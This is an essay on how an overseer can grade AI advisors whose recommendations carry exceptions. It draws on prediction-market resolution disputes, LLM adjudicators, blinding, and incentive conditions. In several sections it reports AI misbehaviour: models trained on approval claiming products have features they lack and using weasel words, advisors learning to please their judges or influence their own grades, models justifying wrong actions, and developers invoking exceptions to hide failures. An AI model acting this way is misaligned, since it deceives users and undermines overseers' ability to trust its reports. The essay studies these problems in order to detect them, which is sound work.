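Experts can judge advice before anyone acts on it, and AI judges could do so more cheaply if they judged as well as experts do. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about, and estimate that a human expert would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points each way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

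A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both figures, but the test would still measure only agreement with experts' preferences. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which proposals were better, and the experts may share blind spots.

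An AI judge's instructions can matter as much as its ability. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' verdicts. With an ordinary prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A stricter prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. An advisor can also learn to write what its judge tends to approve, which is a bigger problem when the judge decides whether an exception happened.

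An overseer can measure a judge's strictness by mixing deliberately bad advice in with the real recommendations. For the mask rule, one fake could be "keep the rule unless admissions rise above 200", which reverses the exception and would end the rule just as the hospitals filled up. If a judge approves that version as readily as the original, its approval is no evidence that the original is good.

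## Deciding whether the exception happened

Any method that grades advice by its results needs a resolution, which is a ruling on whether the exception happened. That ruling can be wrong, and even a small error rate matters when exceptions are rare. Suppose the exception happens in 10 of 100 cases and the adjudicator rules correctly 95% of the time. On average, the adjudicator will correctly find the exception in 9.5 cases and wrongly find it in 4.5. About a third of the 14 cases in which the adjudicator decides the advice no longer applied will therefore be mistakes.

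### How often rulings fail

Forecasting platforms make many of these rulings and keep records of them. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, somebody proposes an outcome when a market ends, and the outcome stands unless somebody else challenges it in time. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) found challenges in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. In a larger set of 802,863 markets, 0.4% ended without a plain yes or no. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026).

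Polymarket's rates are low partly because nearly three-quarters of the markets concerned crypto, finance or sports. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) rated contracts about Africa and Latin America from 0 to 4 for how easy they were to settle. Sports averaged 3.99 and elections 3.98, but foreign policy averaged 1.36 and armed conflict 0.67. An undisputed ruling can also be wrong, because people challenge a ruling only if they notice the mistake and have enough money at stake.

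The earlier tally of a hundred recommendations excluded 15 of 80 cases because nobody could say whether, or when, the exception had happened. That is more than twice the Metaculus rate, but Metaculus writes its questions to be settled, which most advisors don't do with their exceptions.

The source that settles a question makes a large difference.

| What settles the market | Share disputed |
|---|---|
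| Automatic price feed | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Whether a person or news outlet mentions a keyword | 1.64% |

After allowing for topic and date, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those with an automatic feed. The odds were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. Contracts with a clause for awkward cases, such as a postponement, had 3.8 times the odds of contracts without one. Among contracts with such clauses, however, those with fuller coverage had fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that people add these clauses when they expect trouble. That seems likely, so these figures are no reason to leave the clauses out.

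### An invasion and a death

In January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Polymarket had a market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and defined an invasion as starting "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Quartz reported that Polymarket ruled the raid didn't qualify, even though President Trump had said that the United States would "run" the country. The definition depends on what the attackers intended, which nobody can observe directly. The contract's only stated source was "a consensus of credible sources", according to Slashdot's *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela* (2026), and a consensus on the attackers' intent would have been hard to find.

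A clearer exception led to a dispute a few weeks later. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, had a market on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader before March 1. Its rules made an exception for a leader who left office "solely because they have died", as 404 Media reported. In that case, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last price before the death. On February 28, reports emerged that Khamenei had been killed. Kalshi applied the exception, and traders who had expected the full payout filed a $54 million class action, according to Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. Nobody needed to investigate whether the exception had happened. The traders complained that Kalshi had used it to avoid paying them.

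The case also shows why an overseer needs to record more than one date. The rule referred to the last price before the death, but Kalshi used the last price before the news broke, according to Finance Magnates' *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*. The two prices can differ if anyone trades between the death and the news. The ruling may come much later still, which is why *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule. For the mask rule, the committee should record when admissions fell below 200, when the figures arrived and when it made its ruling, so that the department doesn't lose credit for failing to act on a number that nobody had seen yet.

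### Language models as adjudicators

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, people took an average of 13 minutes to settle each question, even with AI assistance, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. The researchers therefore had three copies of Gemini 3 Pro settle 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the rulings and found four errors.

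The error rate was only 4%, but two of the four errors were questions that the system should have annulled. The expert found only three such questions in the sample, so the system missed two of the three. On their own, the Gemini models would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. An adjudicator that almost never answers "unclear" will make the record look clearer than it is.

The models also had difficulty establishing that something had not happened. For example, one question asked whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Gemini found no reports of this and ruled incorrectly. It needed to search the list itself. This weakness matters a lot for advice with an "unless", because the exception usually doesn't happen and the adjudicator has to confirm that it didn't. A lack of news reports is poor evidence about something like a hospital's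 weekly figures, though it is good evidence that no war broke out.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested whether several models do better together. Three older or smaller models each read the same search results and ruled on 1,189 Kalshi questions. The correct answer was "no" for 59% of them.

| Method | Correct rulings |
|---|---|
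| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's arguments | 76.1% |
| Questions with a unanimous, confident vote (47% of the total) | 97.9% |
| The other 53% | about 71% |

Voting helped little because the models often made the same mistakes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Debate made things worse. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, and recommends accepting unanimous, confident rulings and sending the rest to people. Newer models would probably score higher, but a committee could still divide the work this way. With 100 recommendations, it would have to examine about 53 by hand and could expect one mistaken ruling among the others.

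Disputed cases are a harder test. When somebody challenges a Polymarket outcome, the holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. In 2025, in a market with more than $200 million of trading, they decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had not worn a suit when he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed markets and let them search for information from before the final decision. The best model agreed with the voters in 89.6% of cases and the worst in 71.4%. These figures measure agreement with a vote, which may have been wrong. The models may also have found commentary showing which way the argument was going.

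Models are much worse at predicting disputes. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, and the best classified 57% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical model built by Mahrous and Di Pietro did somewhat better. Reviewing the 5% of markets it rated riskiest would have caught 27% of the disputes. A committee could use a screen like this to choose which exceptions to reword, but the screen would still miss most of those that are later disputed.

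### Scoring the unclear cases

Suppose 60 of 100 recommendations have clear rulings and 45 of those 60 succeeded. The advisor's success rate depends heavily on how the overseer treats the other 40.

| Treatment of the 40 unclear cases | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 45 / 60 = 75% |
| Count each as half a success | (45 + 20) / 100 = 65% |
| Count them all as failures | 45 / 100 = 45% |
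| Count them all as successes | (45 + 40) / 100 = 85% |

Leaving out the unclear cases treats them like called-off bets. The result is accurate if those cases would have succeeded as often as the clear ones, but there is seldom reason to believe this. A winter when admissions hover around 200 is probably harder to advise on than one when they never fall below 400. Giving the unclear cases half credit also relies on a guess.

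The last two rows require no guess about the 40 unclear cases. Whatever happened in them, the success rate lies between 45% and 85%. Removing any that turn out not to count can't take the rate outside these limits.

The range is wide, but reporting it can prevent a false conclusion. Suppose a second advisor has 10 unclear cases and 90 clear ones, of which 63 succeeded. Its success rate in clear cases is 70%, compared with the first advisor's 75%. With the unclear cases included, the second advisor's rate could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, so the first advisor could be anything from 28 points worse to 22 points better. Settling one of the first advisor's 40 unclear cases narrows its range by one percentage point. At 13 to 55 minutes each, settling all 40 would take one to five working days, if the evidence exists.

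Half credit has another problem when the overseer uses Brier scores, where lower is better. If the overseer records an unclear outcome as 0.5, a forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, which is better than the 0.09 it would get for a success or the 0.49 for a failure. An unclear outcome therefore improves the advisor's score. Averaging the success and failure scores instead gives 0.29 and removes this advantage. Under either method, an advisor that expects an unclear ruling has a reason to move its forecast towards 50%. If it believes that a fifth of cases will be unclear and 70% of the rest will succeed, its best forecast is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%. Leaving out unclear cases avoids this distortion, but it lets the advisor avoid being graded by choosing a vague exception.

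### Rules fixed in January

The committee can avoid many unclear cases by deciding before the eight weeks begin what will count. For the mask rule, it might use the first figure that the health department publishes each Monday, count only patients admitted because of a respiratory infection, and require two consecutive weeks below 200. The patient with a broken hip would then not count, and the week at 198 would still count as below 200 after the hospitals correct it to 206.

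Precision can make the test less relevant. Metaculus advises against asking when the United States will collapse and prefers a question about the country's score in a future *Freedom in the World* report. Somebody can look up the score, but a country could get a low score without collapsing. A fixed source can also disappear. In the check of Gemini's rulings, three questions needed annulling, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection needed to settle it. A backup source would help, and so would a date by which the committee declares the case unclear.

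Someone also has to apply the rules. Kalshi uses its own staff, with a committee for difficult cases, which is quick but requires everyone to trust Kalshi. A challenge on Polymarket leads to a vote that takes two to four days, and *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that large token holders can sway the result. For a city, a named adjudicator from outside the health department would probably be enough, provided that the adjudicator can rule "unclear". Polymarket's system had no suitable answer when Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners at the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, because it could mark only one outcome as true.

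### Ruling without knowing the outcome

An adjudicator who knows how the winter went can change an advisor's grade through rulings that each look reasonable. As an example, we can take the 40 unclear cases from earlier and assume that only the exception is in doubt. Hospitals got through the winter without cancelling operations in 25 of them and cancelled operations in 15. Under the if-not reading, a case counts only if the exception did not happen.

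| Ruling on the 40 cases | Cases that count | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exception happened in the 25 good winters only | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| The exception happened in the 15 bad winters only | 85 | 70 | 82% |

An adjudicator who doesn't know the outcomes can't favor either result, deliberately or unconsciously. The simplest method is to rule on each week's admissions as soon as they arrive, before anyone knows whether the hospitals will cope. If the committee has to rule afterwards, it can give an adjudicator from another city a file with the outcome removed.

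Hiding the outcome from the adjudicator works well for an exception such as the arrival of a vaccine, because the adjudicator can learn little about the hospitals from the delivery date. If the exception and the outcome come from the same figures, it works badly, since anyone who sees admissions at 150 can guess that the hospitals coped. Removing information can also make the ruling worse if the adjudicator needs it to understand the case. A language model could rule from documents published before a cut-off date, but a model trained after the winter may already know what happened.

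### Keeping the advisor out of its own grade

Even an adjudicator who knows nothing about the outcome may have read the advisor's report. Suppose the advisor adds in January that a brief dip caused by late reporting should not count. If the adjudicator reads that remark in March, the advisor has influenced its own grade. Della Penna proposes settlement factorization, which lets advice affect the decision but not the label, the finding the overseer uses to grade and pay the advisor. Running the same language model once as advisor and once as adjudicator doesn't achieve this separation if the second run can read the first one's report. Models also tend to favor text they recognize as their own.

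The separation doesn't have to be perfect. Della Penna proves that honest advice remains the advisor's best choice if

reward margin > stake in the decision + 2 × sensitivity × leakage

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | The least that honest advice gains over any dishonest alternative, in expected pay, when the label is free of the advisor's influence | $150 |
| Stake in the decision | The most the advisor could gain, apart from its pay, by steering the decision | $50 |
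| Sensitivity | The most that its pay can change when the label changes | $1,000 |
| Leakage | The largest gap between the chance of a given label in the actual process and in a reference process that never sees the report | 4 percentage points |

In the example, the right-hand side is 50 + 2 × 1,000 × 0.04 = $130, which is less than $150, so the advisor earns more by being honest. If leakage rises to 6 points, the right-hand side is $170 and the guarantee no longer holds. The factor of 2 is needed because a biased process can underpay honest advice and overpay dishonest advice at the same time. Della Penna constructs a case in which both happen in full, so no smaller factor would preserve the guarantee.

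Raising the advisor's pay restores the guarantee only if leakage is small enough. With 6 points of leakage, doubling the pay raises the margin to $300 and the right-hand side to 50 + 2 × 2,000 × 0.06 = $290, so the guarantee holds again. With 8 points, leakage alone costs $160 at the original pay, which exceeds the $150 margin. Both amounts grow in proportion to the pay, so no increase is enough.

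Random audits can reduce leakage. If the overseer audits a random share p of cases using the clean process, leakage falls to (1 − p) times its original level. To bring it from 8 points to below the example's limit of 5, the overseer has to audit more than 37.5% of cases. The chance of an audit must not depend on the advisor's report, or the advisor could lie only when an audit was unlikely.

If the adjudicator is a language model, an overseer can test for leakage by running the same case many times with and without the advisor's report. If the model rules that the exception happened in 48% of runs with the report and 40% without it, leakage is at least about 8 points. The test can't show that leakage is small, because another report might have had a larger effect.

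An advisor that writes "unless admissions fall below 200" necessarily supplies part of the test used to evaluate it. The overseer can use the published admission figures as the label and compare them with 200, so that nobody has to interpret the report. That isn't possible for "unless the situation improves materially", because somebody would have to decide what the advisor meant.

Sometimes the only available evidence comes from people with money at stake. Hossain and colleagues propose markets that settle a question from evidence that traders submit, so a trader can influence the ruling by withholding evidence. The markets limit this influence by choosing the ruling at random, with better odds for the side with more evidence. Suppose 60 of 100 pieces favor "yes", and a trader withholds five of them, which other people replace with five for "no". With one setting of the formula, the chance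 of a "yes" ruling falls from 88% to 73%. With a more random setting, it falls only from 55% to 52%, but the ruling then hardly depends on the evidence.

Della Penna's condition leaves several problems open. It assumes that some other scoring method, such as the lottery or the shares described earlier, makes honesty the advisor's best strategy when the label is clean. A label the advisor did not influence can still be wrong, for example if the hospitals miscount. Excluding one advisor's report achieves little if the same company runs three others, or if several advisors agree to support each other's claims. Della Penna also conjectures but does not prove that any advice system meeting certain robustness conditions can be rebuilt in this separated form with almost the same behavior. The theory assumes that the advisor finds its best strategy, which a particular language model may not do.

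## How advice becomes unfalsifiable

A neutral adjudicator is little help if the advisor has an excuse for every bad result. The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In the same sense, advice is unfalsifiable if no observable result would count against it. The table shows how a small change of wording can make the mask-rule advice unfalsifiable.

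| Advice to the department | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Keep the rule unless weekly admissions fall below 200. If they don't, hospitals have a 90% chance of getting through without cancelling operations. | Hospitals cancel operations far more than 10% of the time when admissions stay at 200 or more |
| Keep the rule unless the situation improves materially. | It depends on who decides what "materially" means |
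| Keep the rule unless it would do more harm than good. | Nothing |

The advice in the bottom row makes an exception for exactly the cases in which keeping the rule would be a mistake. Although it sounds prudent, it would be just as true of any other rule in any other city, so the department learns nothing from it.

A forecast of 90% allows for some bad winters, so one city that cancels operations doesn't refute it. But if 40 of 100 such cities cancelled, instead of the roughly 10 the forecast implied, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong, assuming the cities' results were independent. An overseer can therefore test a set of recommendations even when one outcome can't refute any of them individually.

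Some decisions have no similar cases to compare them with. If a government signs an arms treaty because an AI system advised it to, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that without an objective way to separate good choices from bad ones, reasonable people can keep disagreeing about whether a foreign-policy decision was a mistake. Even excellent advice about the treaty would have this problem, so the problem is no reason to distrust the advisor. An advisor whose whole record is untestable deserves more suspicion, because it will usually have had many chances to say something that could turn out wrong.

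### The convenient exception

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. After 30 of the failures, but none of the successes, its developer says that an exception in the advice applied, so the case shouldn't count.

| | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer invokes the exception | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Developer doesn't invoke it | 60 | 10 | 70 |
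| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The published record is 60 out of 70, or 86%, though the advice worked 60% of the time. An advisor whose advice worked half the time could publish a record of 80% by excusing the same share of its failures.

The developer invokes the exception after 75% of the failures and none of the successes, which is the warning sign. If the exception had nothing to do with the results, 30 exceptions would fall on about 12 failures and 18 successes. The chance that all 30 would fall on failures is about one in 35 quadrillion. An overseer can notice this pattern in fewer than a hundred cases. If four of ten recommendations fail and the developer invokes the exception three times, the probability that all three fall on failures by chance is one in 30.

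An honest advisor could also produce this pattern, because a good exception names circumstances in which the action works badly. If a new variant makes masks useless and the department keeps its mask rule anyway, the exception and the failure will occur together. To check whether this explains the pattern, the overseer needs someone who doesn't know the outcomes to judge whether the exception applied in each of the 100 cases, including the successes.

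| Who rules, and what they find | Exceptions among the 60 successes | Exceptions among the 40 failures | Success rate in the other 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, after each failure | 0 | 30 | 86% |
| A blind adjudicator, who finds no link with the results | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| A blind adjudicator, who finds that the exception is a real danger sign | 6 | 24 | 77% |

A milder bias can appear even if every ruling is correct. After a good winter, nobody has much reason to check whether an exception applied. Suppose exceptions applied in 18 successes and 12 failures, but the committee checks only the failures. It removes those 12, keeps all 60 successes, and reports a success rate of 60 out of 88, or 68%. Lakens, in *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism*, quotes Francis Bacon's story of a man who visits a temple and sees tablets left by people who made vows to the gods and survived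 shipwreck. He asks where he can see the portraits of those who made vows and drowned.

### How political experts explained their mistakes

The best-known evidence on excuses comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years and reported the results in his 2005 book. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The three outcomes covered every possibility, so one always came true and the experts couldn't avoid being scored by pointing to an exception.

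The typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, but the group barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Simple formulas that extended recent trends did better than the experts. When Tetlock showed the experts their mistakes, they had explanations. The table applies four of these explanations to the mask-rule example and adds a way for the committee to check each one.

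| Explanation | In the mask-rule example | How the committee could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast weren't met | "The schools never really complied" | See whether the advisor also gives up credit for successes in cities with poor compliance |
| It almost happened | "The hospitals cancelled only four operations" | Mark down successes that were just as narrow |
| Only the timing was off | "Admissions did fall, two weeks later" | Set the deadline in January |
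| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to wear masks for nothing than to fill the wards" | Agree in January how bad each kind of mistake would be |

Any of these explanations may be true. Tetlock's evidence against them is that the experts applied them unevenly. They commonly said their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost nobody offered the same excuse for a rival. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for the excuses, the experts who had done worst still did worse than the others. An overseer could copy this test by giving every advisor credit for near misses and checking whether their ranking changes.

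The forecasters Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained most things with one big idea, did worse than those he called foxes, who drew on many smaller ideas. He compared how much each group changed its mind after a surprise with how much its earlier statements implied it should.

For example, suppose an expert is 70% sure that a government is stable and gives it a 10% chance of falling within five years if so, but a 40% chance if a rival's view is correct. The government falls. By Bayes' rule, the expert's confidence should drop to

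0.7 × 0.1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 37%

Tetlock found that foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, a fox would end up at about 50% and a hedgehog at 64%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way and became more confident.

People also misremember what they predicted. Many of Tetlock's experts recalled giving the eventual outcome a higher probability than they had. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says that neither American liberals nor conservatives expected the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to make such radical reforms, yet nearly everyone felt afterwards that they had been right. Conservatives had said the Soviet Union wouldn't change, and then took credit for forcing it to change.

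Collins partly defends the experts, suggesting that they had little at stake in the survey and may have answered without much thought. That could explain the poor forecasts, but it makes the excuses more striking, since the experts were defending answers that had taken them so little effort.

### Vague words in AI advice

AI systems learned to write from people and can use the same loose wording, even though they have no career to protect. A word such as "possible" lets a reader decide afterwards what the forecast was. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions of likelihood into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but they put "possible" at about 51 on average, compared with 37 for people.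 The human average combines people who put it near zero with others who put it near 50.

If the AI system tells the committee that cancelled operations are "possible", one member may hear a remote risk and another an even chance. After the winter, both can feel that the system was right. The models also gave higher numbers than people did to "unlikely" and "improbable", so a reader may underestimate a risk that a model describes in those words. Asking models to explain their numbers made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models.

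Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether expressions like "very likely" contain useful information in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They listed 115 expressions with the numbers people attach to them, then used the list to convert the wording of two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, into levels of confidence. These levels distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. They did worse than chance in the other, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

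Duan and colleagues then gave each expression a new number, based on how often a model's answers were correct when it used that expression. An overseer could do the same with advice. If events that the AI system calls "likely" happen 55% of the time, the committee should read "likely" as 55%. But this requires many resolved cases, and a new version of the model may use the word differently, so it is simpler to ask for a number in the first place.

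Models also give many wrong answers without any hedge, as *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found with factual questions.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers that contained a hedge | 24.7% |
| Correct answers that contained a hedge | 11.1% |
| Hedged answers that were wrong | 64.0% |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 40.2% |

A hedge is a weak but real sign that an answer is wrong. Given one wrong answer and one correct answer chosen at random, the wording would identify the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several other studies in which models' uncertainty words didn't reliably match how certain the models were.

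Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out context the model needed, such as which of several things the question referred to. A careful answer would be conditional, such as "if you mean this one, then...". Of 471 answers to such questions, only 27 mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. On this evidence, factual answers more often omit a needed condition than add a convenient one. Policy questions may differ. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bullshit* that when models answered political questions, the most common of four kinds of empty or misleading language was the "weasel word", a vague qualifier that avoids a firm claim.

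### Explaining a bad result afterwards

Whether a model justifies a wrong action seems to depend heavily on how someone asks about it. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked three language models to explain an automated agent's actions, including some that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and a Gemini model did so in 19. For instance, the models presented the mistake as a sensible way to save money or as a response to a forecast.

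*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found almost the opposite. Six frontier models tried to pick out the answer written by a teenager and then learned that they were wrong. They blamed the text or the test's setup in only 4 of 603 sessions.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that wording alone made the difference. But the most likely explanation is that the models accepted what the prompt implied. Asking a model to explain an action suggests that it had a good reason, while telling it that an answer was wrong suggests that the answer can't easily be defended. A model may therefore defend its advice if a committee asks in March, "Why did you recommend keeping the rule?", but admit a mistake if told the advice was bad, so neither response is good evidence about the advice.

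A model's fluent admission of bias isn't evidence of better judgment, either. In the teenager study, the model that most readily described its own reasoning as stereotyping also relied most on the stereotype. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations to confabulation, in which people sincerely give false reasons for what they did. This is an analogy rather than a finding about how models work, but it fits both results.

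Explanations given before the result can also mislead, which matters when advice includes an "unless". In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted how a model would answer after an important condition changed, with and without reading its explanation of its original answer. The explanation helped when it stated a rule that the model also followed. But some people switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation that didn't affect the model's new answer. The committee would therefore learn more from "unless admissions fall below 200" than from a persuasive paragraph about the state of the hospitals, if the system does change its advice at 200.

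### Training on approval instead of results

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that people usually give these ratings during or just after the conversation, before they have acted on the advice. Training on these ratings therefore rewards advice that sounds helpful when it is given, whether or not it later turns out well.

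*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) measured the effect with small Llama models that advised simulated shoppers. A shopper scored −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the cheapest scoring highest. As training on immediate ratings continued, the shoppers' satisfaction rose, but their average score fell below 0, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

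The researchers then showed the raters a simulated result of the purchase before they rated the model, and satisfaction and the shoppers' scores rose together. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, because it doesn't depend on what the model told the shopper, so the model can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. The raters in the main experiments were language models, but training on simulated results also did better in an online study with people.

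*Machine Bullshit*, by the same research group, shows how approval training affected the assistant's claims. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8B told a shopper that a product had the feature they wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
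| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When it had no information, the assistant admitted this 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. Training for approval therefore led it to make more unsupported claims, and a shopper could disprove the false ones by opening the box. Liang and colleagues also report more weasel words after training, by 26.8% on one test and about 10% on two others. This result is less certain because a language model did the labelling. It usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

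Some scoring guides reward hedges. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a guide that gives up to four points for phrases such as "in some cases" and "it depends", because they show openness to other views. The guide excludes empty filler, but a judge given only the text can't check whether a caveat will prove useful. A model trained on these scores could earn points for caveats that never help anyone.

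These studies show that small models trained on immediate approval can become less truthful, and that the words models use to express uncertainty are unreliable. An advisor trained this way could plausibly also learn to add wise-sounding exceptions that later excuse its failures, but nobody seems to have tested this. A researcher could test it by training a model on ratings of conditional advice, counting its exceptions before and after, and having a blind adjudicator check whether they describe real dangers. Rating the advice after the results are known wouldn't prevent the problem if the raters accepted the exceptions as excuses.

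### Why caveats deserve some protection

An overseer who counted every invoked exception as a failure would punish good advice. In the earlier example, a vaccine has a 20% chance of arriving. Keeping the mask rule succeeds 60% of the time without a vaccine, and dropping it succeeds 90% of the time with one. Suppose that keeping the rule despite a vaccine succeeds 70% of the time.

| Advice | True success rate | Score if every invoked exception counts as a failure |
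|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 60% = 62% | 62% |
| Keep the rule unless the vaccine arrives, then drop it | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |

The exception improves the city's chances by four percentage points but lowers the advisor's score by 14. An advisor that chose its advice to raise its score would leave the exception out, and departments would keep following their rules in winters when they should drop them.

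Penalizing uncertainty can do similar harm. An advisor that admits it doesn't know can look less competent than one that guesses, even when nobody knows the answer. An overseer who trained a model to remove hedges like those in *Wrong with Confidence* would lose a weak warning of errors without making any answer more accurate.

### Making the exception part of the score

The overseer can avoid both problems by treating the exception as a forecast. In January, the AI system has to state the probability that the exception will happen, and an adjudicator later rules on whether it did, whatever the outcome. The overseer then calculates a separate Brier score for this probability.

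The developer who invoked the exception in 30 of 100 cases would lose something under either ruling by the adjudicator if the system had given the exception a 5% chance each time. If the adjudicator agrees that it happened in 30 cases, the system's average Brier score on the exception is 0.273, worse than the 0.21 that an honest forecast of 30% would have scored. If the adjudicator finds that it happened in only five, most of the excused failures go back into the record.

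A system that forecasts a 30% chance of the exception from the start avoids this penalty, but its forecast also shows the department how limited the advice is. If the forecast is right and the advice succeeds 86% of the time when the exception doesn't happen, the chance that the advice both applies and succeeds is 0.7 × 0.86, or about 60%. The department can see this before deciding how much to rely on the system.

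The overseer would also have far more forecasts to score. Of the hundred recommendations tallied earlier, only eight produced a score for the outcome, but in 85 somebody could tell whether the exception had happened. If the action can affect the exception, as masks affect admissions, the system should give a separate probability for each action, though this brings back some of its incentive to steer the decision towards whichever action is easier to forecast.

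A long list of exceptions also needs a combined probability. Five independent exceptions with a 10% chance each may all sound remote, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. People are bad at assigning probabilities to such lists. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he divided the question into many detailed scenarios, the total rose to an average of 1.58, and to 2.09 for the foxes. Collins reports that making the foxes adjust their numbers to add up to 1 reduced their accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. An overseer should therefore ask for the combined probability first and use the separate ones to check it.

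An exception can be forecast well without being useful. Even if the 50% chance of an "unusual winter" is well calibrated under some agreed definition, the exception "unless it is an unusual winter" would leave the department without advice half the time. In January, the overseer can measure how often each exception applies by testing it on past winters. In the invented figures below, five people who don't know the AI system's advice each read the records of 20 winters. Hospitals cancelled operations in eight of those winters.

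| Exception | Winters excluded, out of 20 | Bad winters excluded, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A new variant spreads | 2 (all five readers agree) | 2 |
| Admissions fall below 200 | 6 (all five agree) | 1 |
| Circumstances change materially | 3 to 15, depending on the reader | 2 to 8 |

The range in the bottom row measures how much freedom the wording leaves. On its widest reading, the exception would excuse every bad winter on record. Excluding bad winters can be justified, since a mask rule may be the wrong policy when a new variant spreads, but the advisor should then say what the department ought to do instead. If the advice is "keep the rule unless a new variant spreads, and in that case close the clinics' waiting rooms", the overseer can still grade a winter with a new variant, using the second recommendation.

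### Counting the cases that dropped out

An advisor's record should include the number of recommendations it made and the number that somebody could score. The developer's 86% is less impressive because it covers only 70 of 100 recommendations. The overseer has to log each recommendation when the advisor makes it; otherwise, failures can disappear from the total too. The log should also give the reason for each missing score, because an advisor is responsible for an exception that nobody could interpret but not for 20 recommendations that departments ignored.

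The share of recommendations that get scored shouldn't become a target, because an advisor could raise it by adding easy ones, such as telling hospital staff to keep washing their hands. The overseer can prevent this by choosing the questions or by deciding in January which recommendations will count.

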